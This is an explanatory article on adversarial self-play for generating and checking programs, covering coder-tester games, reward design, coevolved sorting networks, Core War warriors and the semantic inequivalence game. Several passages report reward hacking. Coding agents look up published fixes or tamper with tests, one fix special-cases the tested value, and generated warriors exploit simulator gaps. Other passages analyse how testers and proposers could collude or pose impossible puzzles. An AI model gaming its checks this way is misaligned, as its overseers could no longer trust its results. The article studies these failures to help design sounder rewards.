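# Adversarial self-play between AI systems for generating and checking programs

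## How games between models produce and check programs

Adversarial self-play for programming is a family of training and checking methods in which AI models work against one another on computer programs. One model writes a program, a task or a deliberate bug, and another tries to show that the program is wrong, solve the task or repair the bug. Developers use the outcome to train one or both models, or to decide whether to trust the code. The models are large language models, which learn to continue text from huge amounts of it, including code. Self-play, a term from board games, means training in which a model's opponent or task-setter is the model itself or another model that is also learning.

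The rules of chess and Go determine the result of every finished game, so a system can play itself millions of times without a referee. Programs have no comparable rules, because whether a program is correct depends on what somebody wanted it to do. Every method in this field therefore needs a substitute for that intention, one that a computer can check programs against often and with little computation.

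### A running example

A specification states, in words or in logic, what a program must do. For example, it might require a program to return the second-largest distinct number in a list with at least two different values. A correct program can remove the duplicates, sort the remaining numbers in descending order and take the second. If a model writes a program that sorts the list without removing duplicates, the program returns the wrong answer whenever the largest number occurs more than once.

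A unit test pairs one input with the output a correct program must give. The test "`[1, 2, 3]` gives 2" misses the fault because both programs return 2. The test "`[5, 5, 3]` gives 3" exposes it because the faulty program returns 5. An input like this, on which a program behaves wrongly, is called a counterexample. One counterexample is enough to show that a program is wrong, but passing a test shows only that the program is right for the input tested.

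Tests can be wrong too. Someone who overlooks the word "distinct" might write "`[5, 5, 3]` gives 5", a test that fails the correct program and passes the faulty one. A test is valid if it runs and its expected output agrees with the specification. Researchers often check validity by running the test on a reference solution, a program they take to be correct. If the reference solution is wrong, this check can accept invalid tests and reject valid ones.

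### What fixed tests miss

Developers usually train models on programming without an opponent. They collect tasks with tests, and the model earns a reward when its attempt at a task passes. Such tests produce both false positives, where a wrong program passes (like the sorting program on `[1, 2, 3]`), and false negatives, where a correct program fails.

Test suites with too few tests let wrong programs pass. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) say in *Code-A1* that carefully curated benchmarks typically have three to five tests per question. They also describe a real case similar to the running example. Their model's program for threeSum, an exercise about finding triplets of numbers with a given sum, mishandled duplicates but passed every human-written test. The list `[-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]` exposed the bug.

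Such gaps may harm training less than expected. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) twice on the same 250 short Python tasks, changing only the tests used to assign rewards. One run used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about 105 per task. In the run with the original tests, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the larger set. Zhang reviewed all of them and found that 47.6% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Many of the others failed because of errors in the extra tests. After 400 training steps, the model trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than the other on tasks outside the training set. The model already made the same mistakes before training, so the weak tests seem to have left existing errors uncorrected more than they taught new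 ones.

False negatives, where tests reject a correct program, seem to do more harm than false positives. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of repair tasks from real software projects. The model sees a description of a fault, and hidden tests decide its reward. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% had a test that rejected some correct fix, for instance because it called an internal function that the description never mentions. Two language models made these judgements, but a suspected flaw counted only if the tests rejected an actual alternative fix, and humans checked a sample. Among the original tasks used for training, the flaw affected 74% of those the untrained model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved, so a task can look hard only because its tests are wrong. Training on audited tasks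 raised pass@1, the chance that a model's single attempt at a task is correct, by 2.4 and 2.7 points on two outside benchmarks. About a quarter of all fixes that passed the tests were wrong, but adding tests that caught a quarter of these made no detectable difference to the trained model.

False positives were fairly harmless in both experiments, which used small models (the second had 9 billion parameters). *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports a different result for coding agents that can search for ways around the tests. Some agents looked up the published fix or tampered with the tests, which is reward hacking (scoring well under a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage). After the team added a judge of task quality and a monitor of the agents' behaviour, the share of tasks resolved through hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share resolved cleanly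 rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve. The experiments don't support a claim that general, but they do show that one reward had to be fixed after agents learned to get around it.

Tasks that people write with care can still have faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor and later audited it as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, some by tests that are too strict and others by tests that accept incomplete work.

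A model learns nothing more from a fixed test once it reliably passes it. A tester that is also learning can read the model's current program and look for an input that breaks it, first a list with a repeated maximum and later perhaps one with negative numbers. In the threeSum case, the tester found the list that revealed the bug only during training. Before that, its tests had missed the bug, as the human tests had. Such a game has a coder, which writes programs, and a tester, which writes tests meant to break them. Other games have a proposer, which sets whole tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. Both kinds of game produce new material that nobody has checked, so many designs include a data gate, a filter that decides which model-made tasks may enter training.

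### From a result to a changed model

A language model writes by drawing each piece of text from a set of probabilities, which training shifts. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and an update makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The common variant in this field is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. GRPO draws a group of answers to the same question and calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely, within limits on how far one update can move the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used GRPO with 16 answers per question and scored code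 by running it against prepared test cases.

The running example shows how good and bad tests affect the advantages. Suppose a model writes eight programs for the second-largest number, two correct and six with the sorting fault. Under the test "`[5, 5, 3]` gives 3", the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each faulty one about −0.58. Under the wrong test, "`[5, 5, 3]` gives 5", the signs flip, and the update strongly discourages the two correct programs. Under "`[1, 2, 3]` gives 2", all eight pass and every advantage is zero. Every advantage is also zero when all eight fail, which is why GRPO learns little from tasks that are far too easy or far too hard, as *RePO* (2025) points out. In the experiment with thin tests, Zhang found that in about 12% of the groups with any passing program, every passing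 program was a false positive. In those groups, all the positive advantage went to code that the larger test set rejected.

Fine-tuning on selected outputs is simpler. The model produces many answers, a filter keeps those that pass, and the model then trains on them. *DeepSeekMath* explains that, unlike GRPO, this method reinforces every correct answer equally and does not penalize wrong ones. In its experiments with a small model on mathematics, GRPO did better, and training on answers from the current model worked better than training on answers from the initial model. Developers often combine the two methods. DeepSeek-AI, for example, ran reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned on selected outputs, then ran reinforcement learning again. Here too, weak tests let wrong answers through the filter. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked 873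 passing attempts from the fine-tuning data of one open coding model. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, including one that added a special case for the exact value the test checked.

### What to pay the tester

Suppose a tester writes a single test for two programs, one correct and one faulty. The table shows the tester's reward under three rules. An impossible test is one that no program can pass, for example because it always reports failure. An empty test checks nothing.

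| Test | Correct program | Faulty program | One point per failure | One point per pass | One point per failure, if the reference solution passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[1, 2, 3]` gives 2 | passes | passes | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| `[5, 5, 3]` gives 3 | passes | fails | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `[5, 5, 3]` gives 5 (wrong) | fails | passes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible test | fails | fails | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty test | passes | passes | 0 | 2 | 0 |

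A tester rewarded only for failures does best with the impossible test. If it is rewarded only for passes, no test scores higher than the empty one. The useful test doesn't rank first under either rule. Worse, it gets exactly the same reward as the wrong test under both, so counting passes and failures cannot distinguish them.

Making the game zero-sum, so that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, does not help. The coder would lose a point for each failure, but the tester's best move would still be to write an impossible test. If the two share the reward for passes, they can collude by making the game easy to raise their joint reward. A proposer rewarded whenever the solver fails likewise has an incentive to set unsolvable tasks, so some designs instead base its reward on the solve rate, the share of a solver's attempts at a task that succeed.

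Only the last column puts the useful test first, and it does so using a correct program that somebody must already have from outside the game. This requirement is easy to meet for exercises with published answers, but it rules out the tasks for which a new program would be most valuable.

### Ways to settle a game

Designers have tried several other sources of that outside information, often in combination.

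- In a match, two programs run in a shared arena and the survivor wins. The rules of the arena take the place of the specification. This suits programs that fight and is no use for the second-largest number.
- Execution means running the code and looking. On `[5, 5, 3]` one of the two programs returns 3 and the other 5. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025) builds a game on such differences: one player alters a program so that it behaves differently on some input, the other must find an input of that kind, and a sandbox runs both versions. The run settles whether the programs differ, and leaves open which one is right.
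- A reference solution does identify the right output, for any task that has one.
- A proof covers all inputs at once. In *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026), a player that claims to have rewritten a program without changing its behaviour must prove it in Liquid Haskell, a language for machine-checked proofs about code. Formal verification more generally is machine-checked proof that a program meets a logical specification on all inputs. If the specification omits "distinct", the sorting program passes.
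- Agreement needs no answer key. Several models write the program independently, all the versions run on `[5, 5, 3]`, and the most common output counts as correct. When most of the models share the same misreading, the misreading wins.
- In a bet, an agent places a wager, a stake that it gains or loses according to whether its prediction comes true, for example that a program will fail some valid test. This rewards an agent for knowing how sure to be. Something else still has to reveal the result.
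- A judge, human or model, can read the program and the players' arguments and name a winner, even where the specification is too vague to run. If the judge understands the code less well than the players do, a well-argued falsehood can win.

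## Programs evolved against opponents

Researchers set programs against evolving opponents long before language models could write code. They used simulated evolution, in which a computer generates many candidate programs at random, scores each one and keeps the best. It then makes the next generation by making small random changes to the survivors (mutation) and splicing parts of two survivors together (recombination). Only the score, called fitness, guides the search. If the score comes from a fixed set of tests, evolution stalls once nearly every candidate passes, as does reinforcement learning.

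### Sorting networks and their parasites

Hillis met this problem while evolving sorting networks (*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, 1990). A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Three numbers can be sorted by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Designers want as few comparisons as possible. For 16 numbers, they had cut the count from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969, and nobody had beaten 60 when Hillis wrote.

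A sorting network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones also sorts any sequence of numbers, so 2^16 = 65,536 tests are enough to check a 16-number network completely. But a faulty network may pass most of those tests. Without its last comparison, the three-number network still sorts seven of the eight sequences of zeros and ones, failing only on (1, 1, 0), which it turns into (1, 0, 1).

Hillis first evolved 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations without opponents. He started every network with the same 32 comparisons, which most of the best known networks share, then scored each network on a sample of inputs and let the better half reproduce. The best network needed 65 comparisons, no fewer than the 1962 design. The populations had settled on reasonable networks that almost any small change made worse. Much of the testing was also wasted, because after a few generations almost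 all the networks sorted most of the test inputs.

Hillis then added a second evolving population, the parasites, each a group of 10 to 20 test inputs. Networks and parasites shared a grid. A network's score depended on how it did on the tests at its location, and a parasite's score was the number of its tests that the network there failed. Whenever a flawed design spread through the grid, tests that exposed the flaw spread after it. The best network from these runs needed 61 comparisons, one more than the record. Runs without parasites tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but Hillis saw no such tendency in runs with parasites, even after tens of thousands of generations. He called the results preliminary and did not say how many runs either figure was based on.

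The parasites could not gain an advantage by posing impossible tests, because they supplied only the inputs, and the correct output for any input is the same numbers in order.

### Programs and tests from a specification

Most programming tasks lack such a simple rule for the correct output. Arcuri and Yao (2007), in *Coevolving Programs and Unit Tests from their Specification*, used a formal specification instead. For the task of finding the second-largest number in a list, the specification could require that the result occurs in the list and that exactly one distinct value in the list is larger. On `[5, 5, 3]` the faulty program returns 5 and fails, because no value in the list is larger. This check doesn't require the right answer, 3, so here too a test only needs an input.

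Arcuri and Yao rewarded programs for passing tests and rewarded tests for making programs fail. *Automatic Software Generation and Improvement Through Search Based Techniques* (Arcuri, 2009) defines the scores using a function c(t, g(t)), which measures how far the output of program g on input t is from satisfying the specification. It is zero when the output is correct. If the specification demands 100, for example, an output of 99 scores better than an output of 0. A program's fitness is the sum of c over all the current tests, which evolution minimizes. Small penalties discourage long programs and errors such as division by zero. A test's fitness is the sum of c over all the current programs, which evolution maximizes.

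Arcuri gives an example of what can go wrong when the tests stay fixed. In it, a program must read the lengths a, b and c of three sides and return 0 if they form no triangle, 1 if all sides differ, 2 if two are equal and 3 if all are equal. Four tests, one per case, use the inputs (5, −2, 3), (4, 3, 6), (9, 9, 16) and (3, 3, 3). A one-line program that returns a + b − c passes all four.

Arcuri's experiments covered seven small problems and compared three ways of choosing tests. One drew new random tests in every generation, another evolved the tests, and the third evolved them in specialised groups, each aimed at a different way of violating the specification. To check whether a final program was correct, he ran it on 10,000 hand-designed tests and read its code if it passed. The table gives the number of correct programs per 100 runs for six setups. The number in brackets is how many runs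 ended with a wrong program that passed all the tests then in use.

| Task | Random tests | Evolved tests | Evolved in specialised groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two elements of a list | 0 (85) | 12 (1) | 18 (0) |
| Classify a triangle | 0 (0) | 0 (72) | 13 (36) |
| Decide whether all elements are equal | 0 (34) | 3 (78) | 3 (71) |
| Put two elements in order, with a swap function supplied | 0 (94) | 18 (66) | 91 (7) |
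| Sort a list, with that ordering function supplied | 97 (2) | 97 (1) | 86 (6) |
| Sort a list from basic instructions | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

Evolved tests helped a great deal on some tasks, such as the swap task, where they almost eliminated the wrong programs that random tests had let through. But in the task about equal elements, more than 70 of 100 runs ended with a wrong program that the evolved tests had not exposed. An opponent's failure to find a fault is therefore weak evidence that a program is correct, unless the opponent is known to be good at finding faults.

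Attempts to evolve a sorting program from basic instructions failed because the score gave partial credit. The specification requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input and to be in order. An empty program meets the first requirement, and a program that writes one constant into every position meets the second. Most populations quickly settled on one of these two programs, an early case of reward hacking.

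Arcuri acknowledged that passing every test did not guarantee that a program was correct. In *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, Krawiec, Błądek and Swan later combined evolution with a solver, software that reasons about logical formulas, to produce provably correct programs.

### Cycling, forgetting and disengagement

When the opponents change, a rising score does not necessarily mean that the programs are improving. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, distinguish a player's perceived performance, measured against its current opponents, from its performance on an outside measure. The two can diverge in several ways.

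In cycling, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Suppose each program has three strengths and wins a match if it is ahead on two of them. If A has strengths (2, 3, 1), B has (1, 2, 3) and C has (3, 1, 2), then A is ahead of B on the first two, B is ahead of C on the last two, and C is ahead of A on the first and last. A search that always looks for a program to beat the current champion can go from C to B to A and back to C, even though each new champion beats the previous one. Watson and Pollack say such a population "chases its own tail".

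Forgetting happens when a program loses an ability that its current opponents no longer test. Suppose a tester finds that a program that returns the second-largest number in a list fails on `[5, 5, 3]`, and the coder adds a step that removes duplicates. Lists with duplicates no longer expose a bug, so the tester switches to negative numbers. If a later rewrite drops the step that removes duplicates, the current tests won't catch the error. The usual remedy is to keep testing programs against old opponents. Evolutionary researchers did this with a "hall of fame" of past champions, and *Code-A1* does it with a replay buffer of failed tests.

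Disengagement happens when one side wins every match. If the tests are so hard that every sorting network fails all of them, a network one comparison away from correct scores zero, just like a network that sorts nothing, and selection is as likely to discard one as the other. GRPO stalls in the same way when a whole group of answers fails, but an evolving population can get worse, because mutation continues while selection no longer removes the harmful mutations. *Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) points out that populations close to the best possible solution are likely to degenerate in this way.

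Their remedy reduces the parasites' "virulence", so that a parasite no longer gains most by defeating everything it meets. This lessened disengagement in a simple counting problem, and *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) reports encouraging results for the same idea on sorting networks. Arcuri addressed the opposite imbalance, where every program passes every test. In his specialised groups, he scored a passed test by how close the program had come to failing it, so the tests still had a direction in which to improve.

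### Core War

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) continued this line of work, using a language model instead of random mutation. The researchers, from MIT and the company Sakana AI, named their method after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name for the hypothesis that species must keep adapting just to survive against competitors that are adapting too.

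The programs play Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction in a simple language called Redcode. The simulator places the warriors at random locations and executes one instruction from each in turn. An instruction called DAT ends any process that executes it, so a warrior can attack by writing DATs where an opponent is about to run. A warrior loses when its last process ends.

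Code and data share the same memory, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code and its own. A single instruction that copies itself into the next cell will move through the whole memory, because the new copy is always the next to run. Human players have developed more elaborate strategies. Bombers scatter DATs through the memory, replicators copy themselves to many places, and scanners search for the opponent before attacking. A warrior can also start extra processes, or threads, all of which its opponent must stop.

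The fitness score rewards both surviving and killing opponents. In a battle of N warriors over T steps, the warriors still alive at each step share N/T points equally. Suppose two warriors fight for the full 80,000 steps and one crashes at step 20,000. Each earns 0.25 points before the crash, and the survivor earns another 1.5 after it, for a final score of 1.75 to 0.25. If both survive to the end, each gets 1 point and the battle is a tie. Kumar and colleagues averaged each result over 20 battles with different starting positions.

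### How Digital Red Queen makes a warrior

The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and alters existing ones. Its instructions contain a short Redcode manual with a few example programs. To mutate a warrior, the model is given the warrior's code and asked to change it in ways that could improve its performance, but it is not given the warrior's battle results. Random edits to Redcode mostly produce programs that do not work, and a model trained on code produces fewer failures. Unlike the coders and testers in reinforcement learning, the model is not trained during the process, so only the collection of warriors improves.

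Within a round, an algorithm called MAP-Elites decides which warriors to keep. It sorts them into a grid according to how many threads they start and how much of the memory they use, and each cell of the grid holds only the best warrior of its kind. The algorithm then repeats a simple loop:

1. Pick a warrior from the grid at random.
2. Have the language model alter it.
3. Run the new version in battle to measure its fitness, its threads and its use of memory.
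4. Store it in the matching cell if the cell is empty or holds a weaker warrior.

A mediocre warrior with an unusual strategy can survive this way and later lead to a strong one. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, so that all warriors competed for one place, results got worse, especially in later rounds.

A run starts with one warrior, and the first round evolves a second to defeat it. The next round evolves a third that must do well in an arena containing both, and so on. Earlier champions stay in the arena unchanged. Keeping them there works against forgetting, because a new warrior still has to cope with the oldest opponents, and it makes cycles less likely. It also weakens the pressure to change, because the tenth opponent alters the arena much less than the second did. *Digital Red Queen*, Sakana AI's summary of the work, describes the method as a minimal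 version of earlier self-play approaches, meant for studying how such contests develop.

### What the growing history changed

For comparison, Kumar and colleagues first ran single rounds against fixed opponents. They evolved one specialist against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 steps of the loop per run. A warrior that the language model wrote in one attempt, without evolution, defeated 1.7% of the human warriors on average, and 22.1% of them lost to at least one of eight such attempts. The evolved specialists together defeated 89.1% and defeated or tied 96.3%.

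The last two figures overstate how well individual specialists perform, because an opponent counts as beaten if any specialist beats it, including the one that evolved against it. Evolution produced a winning program against almost every opponent, but few of these programs worked against many opponents. On average, a specialist defeated or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors.

The researchers then ran the method over many rounds, starting from 96 different human warriors. They measured "generality" as the share of 317 human warriors that a program defeats or ties in one-on-one battles. These battles played no part in selection, so they provide an outside measure, which a contest between evolving opponents lacks. Average generality rose over the rounds, whether each round used only the latest champion or a longer history. One evolved warrior defeated 80.13% of the human warriors and defeated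 or tied 84.54%. The researchers chose it as a strong example, so its results show what the method can produce but are little guide to a typical run.

A longer history reduced cycling. The researchers counted every trio of champions in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. With ten past champions in the arena instead of one, the total across all runs fell by 77%. Some cycles remained, as expected in a game where different strategies have different weaknesses.

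The separate runs also grew more alike in behaviour. The researchers recorded each warrior's fitness against every human opponent, and these scores varied less between runs as the rounds went on. Their measure of the source code, a numerical summary produced by another language model, showed no such trend. Different programs were coming to fight in similar ways, much as birds and bats evolved wings separately. The effect is weak and appears only in the statistics of many runs, and the fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Behaviour also changed less from round to round within a single run, but the researchers partly expected that, since each new opponent changes the arena less.

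The common direction may be partly due to the rules of Core War. Warriors that start many threads did best on average, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of stopping every thread. Under different rules, the same competitive pressure could favour quite different programs.

### What a match proves

A match shows only that a program beat certain opponents in the arena and under the scoring rule used. Most of the specialists could counter the opponent they evolved against but lost to most of the others, so a win against one opponent can be weak evidence of general strength. Testing against 317 human-written warriors gives much broader evidence than testing against one, but the result still depends on which warriors people happened to write.

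The scoring rule matters too. Generality counts ties, so a warrior that stays alive can do well without defeating anyone. The simulator can also have gaps. Kumar and colleagues had to add safeguards against edge cases that the language model's programs exploited, such as numbers that grew exponentially. The simulator counts a win through such a gap even if the game's designers didn't intend to allow it.

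Matches don't check whether a program does what somebody asked for. The language model adds comments explaining its warriors' strategies, but the researchers warn that these comments may be false. A warrior described as a bomber gets the same score whether it wins by bombing or by some accident of its code, so a battle would be the wrong test if the task were to write a bomber. By contrast, testing one of Hillis's networks on all 65,536 sequences of zeros and ones shows whether it sorts, regardless of which parasites it has faced.

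Kumar and colleagues suggest looking for weaknesses in real computer systems before release by attacking them with similar methods. Such attacks could prove that a system has a weakness, but not that it is secure.

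## The semantic inequivalence game

Antonio Valerio Miceli Barone, Vaishak Belle and Ali Payani designed the semantic inequivalence game in 2025 to train language models to reason about code. Two programs are semantically equivalent if they behave alike on every input, even if they are written differently. In the game, one model, the proposer Alice, alters a program so that it behaves differently on some input, and another, the solver Bob, tries to find such an input.

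### How a round works

1. The system picks a program P from a dataset of existing code.
2. Alice writes a variant Q, together with a diverging input, which is an input on which P and Q behave differently.
3. A harness, the software that referees the game, runs both programs on Alice's input. If they behave alike, Alice loses.
4. Bob sees P and Q but not Alice's input, and has to name a diverging input.
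5. The harness runs both programs on Bob's input. Bob wins if they behave differently, and Alice wins if they don't.

Suppose P correctly returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. Alice could write a Q that drops a number only when it equals the one just before it. On `[5, 5, 3]` both programs return 3. On `[5, 3, 5]` P still returns 3, but Q keeps both fives and returns 5. If Bob simply tries a list with duplicates, it may pick `[5, 5, 3]` and lose. To win reliably, it has to choose duplicates that aren't adjacent. Bob wins with any input on which the programs diverge, so `[8, 1, 8]` works as well as Alice's own example. The programs also diverge if they raise different errors, or if one finishes and the other runs forever.

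Alice must supply a diverging input because the harness could not otherwise determine whether one exists. Without this rule, she could win every round by renaming a few variables in P, since Bob would have no difference to find. The harness prevents this by running both programs once on Alice's input to check that they behave differently.

Taking P from a dataset keeps the game close to code that people write. If Alice could choose both programs, it might produce only one narrow kind of artificial puzzle. P does not have to be correct, because the game depends only on whether Q differs from it. The programs in the dataset therefore need no specifications or tests.

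The harness also needs a time limit, because some programs never finish, and it treats a timeout as one more possible output. If the limit were fixed, Alice could add a delay to P that pushes it just past the limit on some input, and the harness would report a difference in speed as a difference in behaviour. The game therefore uses a random limit. A delay tuned to one limit will often fail to produce this false difference under another, while a program that loops forever times out under any limit.

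### How Alice and Bob learn

Miceli Barone and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for both players. They trained it by fine-tuning on selected outputs, without reinforcement learning. To select Alice's outputs, they measured how hard each puzzle was for Bob. If Bob attempts a puzzle N times, its difficulty is

d = 10 × (1 − correct/N)

A puzzle that Bob solves in 3 of 10 attempts has difficulty 7. One that Bob always solves has difficulty 0, and one that Bob never solves has difficulty 10.

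Alice's instructions include a difficulty level. In the training examples, this is the difficulty that the researchers measured, so Alice learns how a variant of difficulty 8 differs from one of difficulty 2. When Alice writes new puzzles, the level is always set to 10. In a second kind of training example, Alice predicts the difficulty of a puzzle it has just written.

Bob trains on its own correct answers, so a puzzle it solves in 3 of 10 attempts yields three worked solutions, and a puzzle it never solves yields none.

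Alice trained for seven rounds, and then Bob trained for one. Alice therefore never played against a trained Bob, so the experiment could not show whether the two would keep improving each other, or would cycle or forget as other coevolving opponents do. Miceli Barone and colleagues attribute the short schedule to their budget (repeating the work costs about $250) and say that Alice's training had not levelled off when they stopped.

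### What Bob learned

After training, Bob found a diverging input more often. His success rate rose from 75.99% to 86.98% on puzzles that Alice made from programs in the training set, and from 88.37% to 91.67% on puzzles made from held-out programs. His failure rate fell by nearly half on the training programs and by a little over a quarter on the held-out programs.

The untrained Bob did much better on the held-out programs than on the training programs. A likely reason is that Alice had practised on the training programs and learned how to disguise changes to those programs in particular. Even on the training programs, Bob solved about three puzzles in four before any training, which corresponds to an average difficulty of only 2.4 out of 10, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when Alice is a serious opponent.

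A bug in the checking harness inflated an earlier result from the game. Such software is easy to get wrong because it has to compare everything a program can do, and even comparing two returned values is error-prone. In Python, for instance, the "not a number" value does not equal itself, so a careless harness would report that a program returning it differs from an exact copy. Alice and Bob both depend on the harness's results, so an error of this kind would reward both of them for a difference that doesn't exist, and further training could make them better at producing it.

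Results on benchmarks outside the game were mixed. MBPP and HumanEval are collections of short Python exercises, and the versions marked "+" add more tests to each exercise. The table shows pass@1 in percent for gpt-4o-mini and a second small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, before and after training as Bob.

| Model | MBPP | MBPP+ | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, before | 82.8 | 69.6 | 87.2 | 82.9 |
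| gpt-4o-mini, after | 84.9 | 70.4 | 87.2 | 82.3 |
| gpt-4.1-nano, before | 87.6 | 72.5 | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| gpt-4.1-nano, after | 86.0 | 72.2 | 90.2 | 87.2 |

HumanEval has only 164 exercises, so the fall from 82.9% to 82.3% is a difference of one exercise and the rise from 84.1% to 87.2% is a difference of five. The MBPP gain for gpt-4o-mini may be inflated because some of the programs in the game came from MBPP's test set. Bob's training included code that solves those exercises, though not their written instructions. With gpt-4.1-nano, the MBPP score fell by 1.6 points. Still, Bob's ability to write programs stayed about the same, which is of some interest because it had trained only to compare them.

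The researchers had also hoped that Bob would get better at spotting security flaws, many of which come from code that does something unexpected in a rare case. On PySecDB, a set of changes to Python projects, the task was to decide whether each change fixed a security problem. Training raised the model's accuracy from 82.43% to 82.51% on this set, and from 55.23% to 55.60% on a set of C and C++ functions. Taking a majority vote over nine answers gave slightly larger gains. But when the model reasoned step by step before answering, the trained version did about half a percentage point worse than the untrained one on both sets.

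Miceli Barone and colleagues report a substantial improvement on one other benchmark, in which a program swaps the names of two built-in Python functions and the model must account for the swap. The game trains a similar skill, since the code looks ordinary but behaves unexpectedly. But DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that had not been trained on the game, scored 94.0% on a tenth of the benchmark, far above the trained Bob.

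### Whether the game has a ceiling

The main theoretical claim for the game is that it sets no upper limit on performance, because Alice can always produce a puzzle that Bob cannot yet solve.

The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program A will ever finish on a given input n. No program can do this correctly in every case, so the problem is undecidable. Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what a program computes, except trivial ones, which have the same answer for all programs. Whether two programs are equivalent is therefore undecidable too.

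Bob's task looks easier, because Bob knows that the two programs differ and only has to find an input on which they do. If both programs finish on some input and return different values, Bob can eventually find such an input by running both programs on the first input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, then on the first three for three, and so on. This procedure fails when the only difference is that one program finishes and the other does not, because Bob can never be sure that a program still running won't finish later.

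Miceli Barone and colleagues use that gap to prove that no perfect Bob exists. For any program A and input n, they build two programs, P and Q, whose inputs are 0, 1, 2 and so on. On input 0, P runs A on n and then returns 1. On every other input, P runs forever. Q returns 1 on input 0, and on any other input x it does what P does on x − 1.

| Input | P, if A halts | Q, if A halts | P, if A never halts | Q, if A never halts |
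|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | returns 1 | returns 1 | runs forever | returns 1 |
| 1 | runs forever | returns 1 | runs forever | runs forever |
| 2 or more | runs forever | runs forever | runs forever | runs forever |

P and Q always differ on exactly one input, which is 1 if A halts and 0 if it doesn't. No Bob can always find this input, because doing so would solve the halting problem.

The real game differs from this proof in two ways. First, Alice controls only Q, because P comes from the dataset. The researchers show that Alice can still build a similar trap around almost any P, provided that P returns different values on at least two inputs. The second difference, the time limit, is a more serious obstacle. Whether a program finishes within ten seconds is decidable, since anyone can run it for ten seconds and see. The researchers answer that it remains undecidable for a checker that must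 finish within the same limit. Alice therefore stays ahead only if it always has more computing resources than Bob and somebody keeps raising the limits.

The theorem shows that Bob will never run out of puzzles it cannot solve. For Bob to keep learning, Alice also has to find puzzles of the right kind and Bob has to solve some of them, but the proof doesn't guarantee either.

### Puzzles that teach nothing

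The researchers give an example that shows how far apart difficulty and learning can be. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length. Computing the string is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to an input that produces it. Alice picks a secret input, computes its hash and writes the hash into Q:

```python
def Q(x):
    if sha3_256_of(x) == SECRET_HASH:
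        return "Bananas"
    return P(x)
```

Q behaves exactly like P unless the hash of the input matches the stored value. The puzzle is valid because Alice knows the secret input, and one run confirms that the programs differ on it. Bob can understand every line of the code and still have no way to find the input except by guessing. SHA-3-256, the hash function in the example, has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. At a billion billion guesses a second, making that many guesses would take more than 10^51 years.

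Alice gets the maximum difficulty score for this puzzle, and Bob gets no correct answers to train on. GRPO would also stall, since every attempt would fail. Showing Bob the secret input afterwards would not help, because it contains no pattern that carries over to the next puzzle. Once Alice discovers the trick, it can repeat the trick with any P in the dataset, and the game is no longer useful for training.

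Trying every possible input would eventually solve the hash puzzle, so its difficulty does not come from undecidability. Bob reaches practical limits long before the theorem's logical limit applies. Because Alice follows all the rules, no validity check will catch this degenerate strategy, which makes it different from renaming variables.

It did not arise in the experiments. Alice could not run code, and a language model can hardly compute such a hash by writing text alone. An agent with a Python interpreter could do so easily. Alice could also bring learning to a halt without cryptography, by improving so much faster than Bob that Bob stops solving anything.

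For both cases, Miceli Barone and colleagues propose a lower target difficulty. At a target of 10, Alice does best when Bob always fails, so the game is zero-sum as long as her puzzles are valid. At a target of 7, she does best when Bob solves 30% of the attempts, and a hash puzzle misses the target by three points. The game becomes positive-sum, so both players can gain at once, and Alice acts more like a teacher. As Bob improves, puzzles that used to score 7 drop to 5 or 4, and Alice has to find harder ones.

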